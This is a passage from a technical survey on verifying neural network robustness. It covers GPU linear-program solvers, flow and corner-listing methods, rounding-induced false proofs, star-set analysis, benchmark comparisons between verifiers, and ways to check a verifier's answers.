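| Input box | 0.05z₁ − 0.1z₂ | 0 | z₁ = 2, z₂ = 1 |
| First triangle | y₁ − 0.05z₁ | 0 | z₁ = 0 |
| Second triangle | −y₂ + 0.1z₂ | −1.1 | z₂ = −11 |

The input piece is a simple sum over a box. For each triangle, the method evaluates the expression at the three corners and keeps the smallest value. The minima add up to −1.1, which is a valid lower bound on f. Any other Lagrange multipliers would also give a valid bound, because the multiplier terms cancel whenever the copies agree, as they do for every actual input.

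To improve the bound, the method moves each price in proportion to the disagreement:

new ρ = ρ + step × (ReLU copy of z − affine copy of z).

The disagreements here are 0 − 2 = −2 and −11 − 1 = −12. A step of 0.002 changes the multipliers to −0.054 and 0.076, and the bound rises to −0.892. With suitable steps, the bound approaches −0.83, the optimum of the linear program.

Bunel and colleagues also tested a proximal version, which adds a penalty on the square of each disagreement. Operator-splitting methods similarly solve general linear programs by alternating between easier subproblems and bringing their solutions into agreement. Blin and colleagues credit a 2020 project by Nair and colleagues with first using such a method to solve batches of linear programs on a GPU for branch and bound.

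The next table compares the proximal method with Gurobi inside the same branch-and-bound verifier on CIFAR10 networks, with a one-hour limit per problem. Each cell shows the average time in seconds and the share of problems that timed out.

| Network | Gurobi | Proximal method |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,589; 11% | 369; 6% |
| Wide | 2,912; 51% | 891; 18% |
| Deep | 3,007; 54% | 385; 7% |

The proximal method's bounds were slightly looser, so it needed more splits, but it handled 200 to 300 subproblems at once. Gurobi solved them one by one on a single CPU, so part of the difference is due to hardware. Both versions took their hidden-layer bounds from quicker methods and used the relaxation only for the output.

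The same approach can also bound hidden neurons. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) reports running up to 45,000 bounding computations at once by batching over many subproblems and all the neurons of a layer.

### The primal-dual gradient method

The primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) works on any linear program, including a star's. Lu and Yang describe it as the core of cuPDLP, a solver for GPUs. To maximise Vᵢα over a star, it keeps a point α and a vector y with one multiplier for each row of Cα ≤ d. It repeats two updates:

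α⁺ = clip(α + τ(Vᵢ − yC))

y⁺ = max(0, y + σ(C(2α⁺ − α) − d))

Here "clip" moves each variable back into its range, and τ and σ are step sizes. The first update moves α to raise the objective minus a penalty for the constraints. The second raises the multiplier of any constraint that α violates and lowers the others. Using 2α⁺ − α, which extrapolates one step ahead, helps the method converge. The method converges if τσ is less than 1 divided by the square of C's largest singular value.

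The point α is usually outside the star until the method has converged, so the objective there is not a safe bound. But the multipliers give one at every step. For any y ≥ 0, let r = Vᵢ − yC. If each αⱼ ranges from aⱼ to bⱼ, then

max Vᵢα ≤ y·d + Σⱼ max(rⱼaⱼ, rⱼbⱼ).

This holds because y·(d − Cα) is never negative inside the star, so adding it to the objective cannot lower the maximum. The maximum over the box is then a simple sum.

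In the first worked example, z₂ = −5 + 4α₁ + 2α₂ and the only row besides the box is α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. Starting from zero with τ = σ = 0.5 gives:

| Step | α | y | Safe upper bound on z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | (1, 0.75) | 2.75 | −0.25 |

With y = 0, the formula gives the old box sum. The first step proves that the neuron is stable, and the second gives the exact maximum. The bound then gets worse for a while, so the analysis should keep the best bound found so far.

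The same formula makes it safe to stop other solvers early. If the simplex method stopped at the corner (0, 1), its value of −3 would be too low for an upper bound, because z₂ can reach −1. The analysis can instead take the solver's current multipliers, replace any negative ones with zero, and compute the sum. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses the same property for constraints that link several neurons. Such a bound may be loose, though. When Bunel and colleagues stopped Gurobi's dual simplex early, the bounds became much worse and the time saved was not comparable.

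### Solving a whole layer in one batch

Blin and colleagues run PDHG on many programs at once by storing each program's α and y as columns of two matrices. Every program uses the same C, so one matrix product updates the whole batch. On one test problem, multiplying 512 columns took no longer than multiplying 32. Blin and colleagues also average each new point with an earlier one and occasionally restart, which speeds up convergence.

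Blin and colleagues tested the batched method on 20 neural network verification problems with about 900 to 1,700 constraints each, minimising and maximising every variable. Gurobi's dual simplex, solving the programs one after another, averaged 380 seconds per problem. The batched method took 15 seconds on an Nvidia B200 GPU. The speedup ranged from 11 to 44 times and averaged 25.7, which they compare to 26 CPU cores working with perfect efficiency.

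The comparison slightly favors the GPU, because the batched method always stopped at its limit of 100,000 steps and left 6% of the programs unfinished. Gurobi's dual simplex needed about 500 to 900 steps per program. The primal simplex method is better suited to a change of objective and might have needed fewer.

Small programs gain less from a GPU. Gurobi averaged about 126 milliseconds per program here but 0.17 milliseconds on the five-variable ACAS Xu programs, which leaves little time for a GPU to save. Blin and colleagues found that a simplex method on 28 threads, stopped after 200 steps per program, was faster than their batched method on most problems from a general library of integer programs.

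Batching works best when the programs share a matrix. *PaNGEA* (2026) batches subproblems that differ only in their variable bounds, which also spreads the launch time of each GPU operation over the batch. *B³-PWL* (2026) simplifies each program before solving it. This leaves every program with a different matrix, so the method needs a special multiplication routine.

Exact analysis can use the same constraint matrix for all pieces within a layer. Splitting on neuron i gives both pieces the same new row, Vᵢα, with −cᵢ as its lower limit in one piece and its upper limit in the other. A piece that hasn't split on that neuron can leave the row without limits. In the next layer, the pieces have different generators, so their new rows differ.

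Tests for empty stars and max-point candidates need a solver that can prove infeasibility. *H-PDLP* (2026) presents a GPU solver that can return multipliers certifying infeasibility, like the β-CROWN multipliers that proved the piece was empty in the two-neuron example.

### Constraints that turn the program into a flow problem

Another way to make the programs faster to solve is to allow only simple constraints. In a hexatope, each constraint limits the difference between two variables, αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b. An octatope also allows sums, so its constraints have the form ±αᵢ ± αⱼ ≤ b. Both can also express ranges for single variables, since a range limits a variable's difference from one fixed at zero.

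Bak and colleagues show that optimising over these sets reduces to minimum-cost flow, the problem of shipping goods through a network as cheaply as possible. For a hexatope, the network has one node per variable. A constraint αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b becomes a route from node j to node i that costs b per unit. A positive coefficient in the objective becomes a demand at that variable's node, and a negative one becomes a supply. The amounts shipped are the dual multipliers, and the lowest total cost equals the maximum of the objective.

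An octatope first needs two nodes per variable, pᵢ for αᵢ and nᵢ for −αᵢ. In the first worked example, maximising 4α₁ + 2α₂ becomes maximising 2p₁ − 2n₁ + p₂ − n₂. Node n₁ supplies two units and n₂ supplies one, while p₁ needs two and p₂ needs one. The useful routes are:

| Route | Constraint | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ to p₁ | α₁ ≤ 1 | 2 |
| n₂ to p₂ | α₂ ≤ 1 | 2 |
| n₁ to p₂ | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 | 1 |
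| n₂ to p₁ | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 | 1 |

Shipping everything along the first two routes has a total cost of 6, which is the box sum. Sending one unit along each of the last two routes and the remaining unit from n₁ to p₁ reduces the total cost to 4, which gives the exact bound z₂ ≤ −5 + 4 = −1.

Some flow algorithms have a worst-case running time that depends only on the size of the network, not on the numbers in it. No such algorithm is known for general linear programs. According to a textbook that Bak and colleagues cite, the network simplex method runs 200 to 300 times as fast as ordinary simplex.

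When Bak and colleagues timed the 38,748 ACAS Xu programs, a network simplex routine from a Python library took 1.9 milliseconds per program, about 11 times as long as Gurobi's 0.17 milliseconds. The routine also failed on 0.65% of the programs because of numerical problems, while Gurobi always returned a result. Bak and colleagues blame the implementation and expect better flow software to change the result. Even with faster flow software, some general linear programs would remain, because a split usually adds a constraint that fits neither the hexatope nor the octatope form, such as 4α₁ + 2α₂ ≥ 5, and enclosing the cut set in a new hexatope or octatope requires solving them.

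### Listing the corners

Yang and colleagues test max-pooling layers by checking a list of the set's corners, and they use the same list for ReLU layers. A neuron's bounds are its smallest and largest values at the corners. An affine layer maps each corner separately and doesn't change how the faces fit together. A split sorts the corners by the sign of the neuron's value and creates a new corner on every edge whose ends have opposite signs. In the first worked example, the cut removes (1, 1) and creates (1, 0) and (0, 1).

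Each extra variable doubles the number of corners of a box, because every old corner appears at both ends of the new range. It also triples the number of faces, counting corners, edges and the box itself. A box in 5 variables has 32 corners and 243 faces, while one in 20 variables has about a million corners and 3.5 billion faces. Over-approximate analysis adds a variable for every unstable neuron, and each added variable can nearly double the number of corners.

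Yang and colleagues tested small image classifiers on changes to a single pixel, which has only three colour values. Their method computed roughly 900 output sets per second. It finished all 100 test images within the limit of one hour per image at each of four sizes of change. NNV's exact method finished only at the smallest size and ran out of memory at the others, with 128 GB available.

Corner lists stay short if the analysis covers only two neurons at a time. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) uses Lagrangian decomposition but groups the neurons into pairs. The possible values of a pair form a two-dimensional zonotope, and one with m generators has only 2m corners. The minimum of each piece of the decomposed problem is always at a corner, at a point where an edge crosses an axis, or at the origin if the zonotope contains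 it.

In the two-neuron example, the corners of (z₁, z₂) are (−6, −11), (−2, −7), (−2, −3) and (2, 1). The smallest value of y₁ − y₂ at these corners and the axis crossings is 0, which is the true minimum. Using a separate triangle for each neuron gives −0.83. Jordan and colleagues report tighter bounds in less time than the triangle-based linear program on digit and CIFAR10 networks.

### Rounding errors and false proofs

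Solvers have limited precision and accept points that violate the constraints by a small tolerance. If a neuron's true upper bound is 10⁻⁷ but the solver returns −10⁻⁷, the analysis replaces the neuron's output with zero and loses a small part of the reachable set. Later layers can magnify this loss. Wrongly reporting a star as empty is a worse error, because the analysis then discards the whole star.

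Blin and colleagues guard against such errors with a strict tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and a safety margin on every bound. The multiplier formula is valid for any y ≥ 0, so it does not depend on the solver's tolerance. The analysis can cover the remaining error, from rounding in the sum, with directed rounding, which rounds every operation up for an upper bound and down for a lower one.

But the star's own numbers also contain rounding errors from earlier layers. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) handles this problem in another setting by bounding the error in each stored number, calculating how much those errors could change the result, and subtracting that amount from its lower bound.

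Computing with exact fractions avoids rounding. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes storing the multipliers behind each bound so that a separate program can check them in exact arithmetic. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) proves that, with enough digits and suitable tolerances, the simplex method takes the same steps as with exact fractions.

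The network's own calculations also have rounding errors. Computers can get different results for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), so a network's output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that interval bounds contain the computed output if they are calculated with the same order of operations as the network. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic or a different order may not hold for the deployed network.

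Tsao and Talbot (2026) found wrong answers from current verifiers in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. They gave each verifier five minutes per problem on nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a benchmark with known answers. They turned off the attacks that verifiers normally run first to look for counterexamples.

| Verifier | Correct | Unsafe network declared safe | No answer |
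|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| PyRAT, CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU or GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU or GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Tsao and Talbot attribute the false proofs to rounding, but they did not trace the individual errors, so other faults are possible. PyRAT's results fit their explanation. Its CPU version uses directed rounding and made no errors, while its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which cannot control the rounding direction. In the 2025 competition, with attacks turned on, α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark.

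They also compared Gurobi with an interval solver on a set of trigonometric equations, and three of Gurobi's six values fell outside the guaranteed ranges. The differences were only around 10⁻¹⁴, and the problem was not a linear program, so this is weak evidence about the bounds in a star analysis.

Tsao and Talbot's own verifier, JET, uses no linear programs. It keeps an interval for every value in the network, applies directed rounding on CPU and GPU, and halves the input ranges until it can settle each part. Intervals ignore how neurons' values depend on each other, so the bounds are loose, and JET settled only two of the three small problems and none of the medium or large ones.

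## Choosing a method and checking its result

An analysis can fail by running out of time, running out of memory, or returning "unknown", and fixing one of these failures often makes another worse. For example, skipping linear programs saves time but makes "unknown" more likely. An analyst therefore has to find out which failure is occurring before choosing a method.

### A working order

Searching for a counterexample first makes sense because a single unsafe input is enough to show that the network is unsafe. Even a basic search finds most counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, which uses a standard gradient attack, found 1,007 counterexamples, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182.

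If the search finds nothing, the analyst can work through these steps:

| Step | When to take it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Profile a short run | Always | Time and memory per layer, linear programs solved, unstable neurons, contested windows |
| 2. Propagate bounds | Always, as the first attempt at a proof | Time, and the worst margin between the right label's score and any other |
| 3. Use star sets with a prefilter | Step 2 returns "unknown" | Share of neurons the filter settles, variables in the final star, worst margin |
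| 4. Add a relaxation factor | Step 3 runs out of time while bounding neurons | The factor, programs skipped, unstable neurons in later layers |
| 5. Split exactly | Step 3 returns "unknown" | Number of sets after each layer, share of sets proved safe |

The profile shows whether linear programs take enough of the running time to be worth reducing. The solver needs its own timer, because the time for ReLU layers also includes estimating the ranges of millions of neurons. In the ImageStar tests, ReLU and max-pooling layers dominated the VGG19 run. But on VGG16, a slightly smaller network, Tran and colleagues measured 59 to 61 seconds for over-approximate analysis in all 12 settings, even when they doubled the input range. Larger input sets usually mean more linear programs, so other work probably took most of that minute. Doubling the input range and seeing which layers slow down is a useful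 test on any network.

Propagated bounds come next because their running time hardly depends on the size of the input set. Tumlin and colleagues compared NNV's relaxed star method with the DeepPoly implementation in a MathWorks library, using 25 images and a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Both methods proved all 25 images robust at every size of pixel change tested. DeepPoly took about 10 seconds at each size, while the star method's time rose from 6 seconds at a change of 1/255 to 35 seconds at 8/255.

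A relaxation factor can help only if the full star method doesn't finish. If the full method finishes with "unknown", looser bounds won't produce a proof.

NNV's competition entry nevertheless tries the relaxed method first, then the filtered one, then exact analysis. This order saves time if the relaxed method settles enough problems by itself. Tumlin and colleagues' results include one case where this order would save time and one where it wouldn't. Their relaxed runs used a relaxation factor of 0.5, and every run had a 15-minute limit.

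| Problems | Method | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown | Timeout | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | Relaxed | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| | Over-approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 |
| | Exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58 |
| RL benchmark | Relaxed | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| | Over-approximate | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 |
| | Exact | 32 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 5.4 |

(The averages for exact analysis evidently leave out the timeouts. Nine runs of 900 seconds would alone bring the average of 20 runs above 400.)

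On the RL problems, the relaxed method takes 57% as long as the full method and settles 92% of the problems. Running it first, then the full method on the remaining problems, would take about 4.6 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the full method alone. On ACAS Xu, the relaxed method takes 43% as long but settles only 15% of the problems, so running it first would increase the total time from 13.8 to 17.7 seconds. In general, running the relaxed method first saves time if the percentage of problems it settles is larger than its running time as a percentage of the full method's.

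Exact splitting suits networks with few inputs, but even on ACAS Xu it proved two fewer problems than over-approximate analysis because nine runs timed out. If the number of sets keeps multiplying from layer to layer, the run is unlikely to finish.

For image networks where many pixels can change, branch and bound with propagated bounds is usually a better choice than exact star sets. Over-approximate stars can fail to prove any problem safe on such networks, as happened with NNV's method on OVAL21, a set of 30 problems for convolutional networks. NNV found 10 problems unsafe, left 14 unknown and timed out on six.

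A relaxation factor tends to add variables and enlarge the star, so running out of memory needs a different remedy. An analyst can go back to propagated bounds, store the generators in a sparse format, or divide the input set into parts, each with fewer unstable neurons, and analyse them one at a time.

If one tool can't solve a problem, another may. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* finds that the leading verifiers complement one another, with none consistently ahead. In the fully connected category of the 2022 competition, for instance, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, each solved many problems that the other did not.

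### Stars against DeepPoly and DeepZ

Published comparisons can help in choosing a method, but their details matter, as in the ImageStar paper's digit tests described earlier. The table shows how many of the 100 images each method proved robust, and how long it took, at the largest setting (25 attacked pixels on average and δ = 0.015).

| Network | ImageStar | DeepPoly, as re-implemented in NNV |
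|---|---|---|
| Small | 71; 119 s | 65; 54 s |
| Medium | 88; 2,462 s | 38; 3,148 s |
| Large | 99; 1,523 s | out of memory |

DeepPoly was twice as fast on the small network and proved nearly as many images robust, but on the medium network it was slower and much less precise.

Tran and colleagues wrote this version of DeepPoly themselves, and a re-implementation can perform very differently from the original tool. Their version of the zonotope method proved none of the digit images robust. On one image it took 93 seconds, while the star method took 0.74.

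The original zonotope tool, DeepZ, did far better on a colour-image network with two max-pooling layers. For the smallest attack, DeepZ and ImageStar both proved all 48 images robust, in 115 and 78 seconds respectively. For the largest, DeepZ proved 44 in 129 seconds, and ImageStar proved 46 in 468. DeepZ was faster on large input sets because it solves no linear programs. The two tests used different networks, so they don't show how much of the zonotope method's poor result on digits was due to the re-implementation. But they are a good reason to distrust the DeepPoly column too.

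The star method's running time also depends on the software. In 2025, Tran, Choi and colleagues repeated the digit test in *StarV*, which presents a Python reimplementation of the star methods. On the medium network at the largest setting, StarV and NNV each proved 88 images robust. NNV took 5.4 seconds, apparently per image, and StarV's fastest version took 0.64 seconds. Both tools use the same over-approximation, so differences in code alone can produce an eightfold speed-up.

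Tests on very small input sets can fail to show differences between methods. Tran and colleagues also tested ImageStar and their DeepPoly on 20 bell pepper photographs with the VGG networks, using short line segments like those described earlier. On VGG16, both methods proved 85% of the images robust in every setting, and their times nearly always differed by only a few percent. Sets this small leave almost no neurons unstable, so a tighter relaxation can improve little.

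### Sparse sets on VGG16

StarV can also analyse VGG16 when many pixels change independently, which requires far more generators than a line segment does. Each generator takes 25.7 MB in the first block of the network, so 3,000 generators take 77 GB before the software makes any copies.

StarV's SparseImageStar avoids most of this by storing only the non-zero entries. It flattens each generator image into a column of a sparse matrix. Flattening removes the information about which pixels are neighbours, so StarV shifts the stored indices to find which entries each filter weight multiplies. It can then convolve the sparse matrix without rebuilding any images. For an attack on 20 pixels, the sparse sets took at most 39 MB, while ordinary ImageStars took up to 0.59 GB.

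StarV's developers tested it on one photograph of corn, using a computer with 126 GB of memory and a time limit of 12 hours. Times are in seconds.

| Pixels attacked | StarV, sparse | nnenum | β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 643 | 744 | 26,782 | timeout | out of memory |
| 400 | 1,089 | 1,355 | timeout | timeout | out of memory |
| 1,000 | 2,512 | timeout | timeout | timeout | out of memory |
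| 3,000 | 7,709 | out of memory | timeout | timeout | out of memory |

StarV's own ordinary ImageStars also ran out of memory on all four attacks. Since they come from the same tool as the sparse ones, this is good evidence that sparse storage accounts for the difference.

The comparison with the other tools is weaker. StarV's developers ran it themselves, on a single image. For nnenum and both CROWN versions, they rewrote the network's pooling layers as ReLUs, which adds neurons and can loosen the bounds. α,β-CROWN may not have needed this, since its team says it supports max pooling directly.

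Each attacked pixel could also change by only 0.001/255, or a thousandth of one brightness level. An ordinary 8-bit image stores only whole levels, so it can't represent such a change.

The size of the final stars shows that few neurons became unstable. With 3,000 attacked pixels, the output star had 4,871 variables. If each attacked pixel started with one variable, relaxation added only 1,871, although VGG16 has about 15 million ReLUs and pooling windows. StarV's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables, at 1.6 to 1.8 seconds per variable. It would probably have grown faster if large linear programs had taken up most of the running time. The test therefore shows that sparse storage can handle thousands of generators, but it provides little evidence of how StarV would perform with thousands of unstable neurons in every layer.

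### Independent results for networks with pooling

The international competition avoids some of these problems because the organisers run every tool and its developers choose the settings. Each team picks one of several rented machines of equal cost. One has 64 processor cores, 256 GB of memory and no GPU, while another has 32 cores, 128 GB and a GPU. Teams can therefore choose more memory for a star method that needs it, or a GPU for a bound-propagation method that needs one.

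For each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and the others get scores in proportion. The 2026 competition had an extended track with six benchmarks, two of which, CCTSDB-YOLO and Collins Aerospace, contain max-pooling layers. Ladner and colleagues give these totals:

| Tool | Extended track, out of 600 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 600 |
| Vibecheck | 574 |
| PyRAT | 478 |
| NNV | 271 |
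| n2v | 178 |
| CORA | 158 |

α,β-CROWN must have had the best or joint best result on all six benchmarks, including the two with pooling. Vibecheck must have scored at least 74 on each. (n2v is a new Python successor to NNV that solves its linear programs in batches.)

The main track included traffic-sign networks with max pooling and VGG16, with 18 VGG16 problems ranging from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 numbers in the image. α,β-CROWN lost 56 of the 2,400 possible points across the track's 24 benchmarks, so it scored at least 44 on VGG16, even though it solved none of the four problems in StarV's test. The competition allowed an average of 20 minutes per VGG16 problem, which would have been enough for the two smallest attacks in StarV's test but not for the other two.

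These totals don't show whether a tool's points came from proofs or counterexamples. One of the pooling benchmarks, Collins Aerospace, had only six problems.

### Trading certainty for scale

When no sound method finishes, NNV offers a probabilistic mode that runs the network on random inputs instead of pushing a set through its layers. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe how it works. The simplest version has four steps:

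1. Run the network on random permitted inputs, and record the average cₖ of each output and its largest distance τₖ from that average.
2. Run it on m new random inputs, and give each one a score, the largest value of |yₖ − cₖ|/τₖ over all its outputs yₖ.
3. Sort the scores and take the second largest, R.
4. Return the box in which each output lies between cₖ − τₖR and cₖ + τₖR.

Only one of the m new outputs falls outside this box. Tumlin and colleagues use m = 9,230. If the box missed 0.1% of inputs, about nine outputs would fall outside it on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be just under 0.1%. This gives 99.9% confidence that the box contains the outputs of at least 99.9% of inputs. Lowering the permitted miss rate to one in a million would take about 9.2 million samples.

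A box fits poorly when thousands of outputs vary together. Hashemi and colleagues therefore find the main directions in which the sampled outputs vary and build a convex set around the samples along those directions. They use the scores only to bound the remaining error. The result is a star, so NNV can check it against the unsafe region with its usual linear programs.

The probabilistic mode's running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process one input, and unstable neurons don't affect it. Tumlin and colleagues used this mode to test three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector. According to this mode, all three properties held, and each test took 111 to 132 seconds. Hashemi and colleagues applied it to three segmentation networks with 5 to 15 million parameters, and runs took 6 to 18 minutes on average.

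A probabilistic guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 independent inputs, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. About 99.9% of the sums fall between −19 and 19, but an attacker who sets every input to 1 gets 100. A probabilistic result is useful for estimating how often random noise causes errors, but it can't rule out an attack.

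### Checking the answer

An analyst can test the bounds by running a few thousand permitted inputs through the network and comparing every neuron's value with its bounds. If a value lies outside by more than rounding error, the analysis is wrong, and the first layer where this happens is where to look for the bug. The misprinted triangle constraint described earlier would fail this test immediately because it produces an empty star. ACT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, makes this comparison automatically.

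The samples should include corners of the input set and the points where the solver found each neuron's minimum and maximum, since random samples rarely come near the extremes. For the same reason, a wide gap between the sampled range and the claimed bounds doesn't prove that the bounds are loose. Hashemi and colleagues used a million samples to measure this gap for one network, and also counted how often an output fell outside the bounds.

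A "safe" result is worth testing by enlarging the input set until it contains a known counterexample and running the same analysis again. If the tool still reports "safe", it has a bug. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, applies this idea with networks whose designers built in counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find.

The analyst can check every counterexample by running it through the real network. If an output star overlaps the unsafe region, the solver returns values for the predicate variables. Substituting the values of the original variables into the input star gives the input to run. If the analysis was over-approximate, the network may classify this input correctly, in which case the overlap is a false alarm, at least at that point.

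The competition's rules for 2026 are a good model. The input must satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of standard software. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the constraints, which could turn a safe problem into an unsafe one. Under the new rules, an output that misses the unsafe region by at most 10⁻⁴ still earns full points, but it doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

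Replaying counterexamples catches real mistakes. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum. Agate, a new tool, had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. A tool loses 150 points for each wrong answer, as many as it earns for 15 correct ones.

Tighter bounds can prove safety where looser ones return "unknown," so it helps to tighten them before treating an image as unsafe. On the medium digit network, the re-implemented DeepPoly left 62 of 100 images unproved. ImageStar proved 88 of the same 100 safe, so at least 50 of those 62 were safe.

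But the network can also be unsafe when the result is "unknown". On VGG19, over-approximate analysis returned "unknown" in four settings with at least 98% of the attack applied to a bell pepper photograph. Exact analysis found the network unsafe in all four, in 68 to 205 seconds. In one counterexample, the network classified the pepper as a strawberry.

The worst margin from each run can help decide what to try next. If it moves towards zero as the relaxation factor falls, solving more of the programs may complete the proof. If it is still negative after the analysis has solved every program, the remaining options are splitting, constraints that link several neurons, or a longer search for a counterexample.
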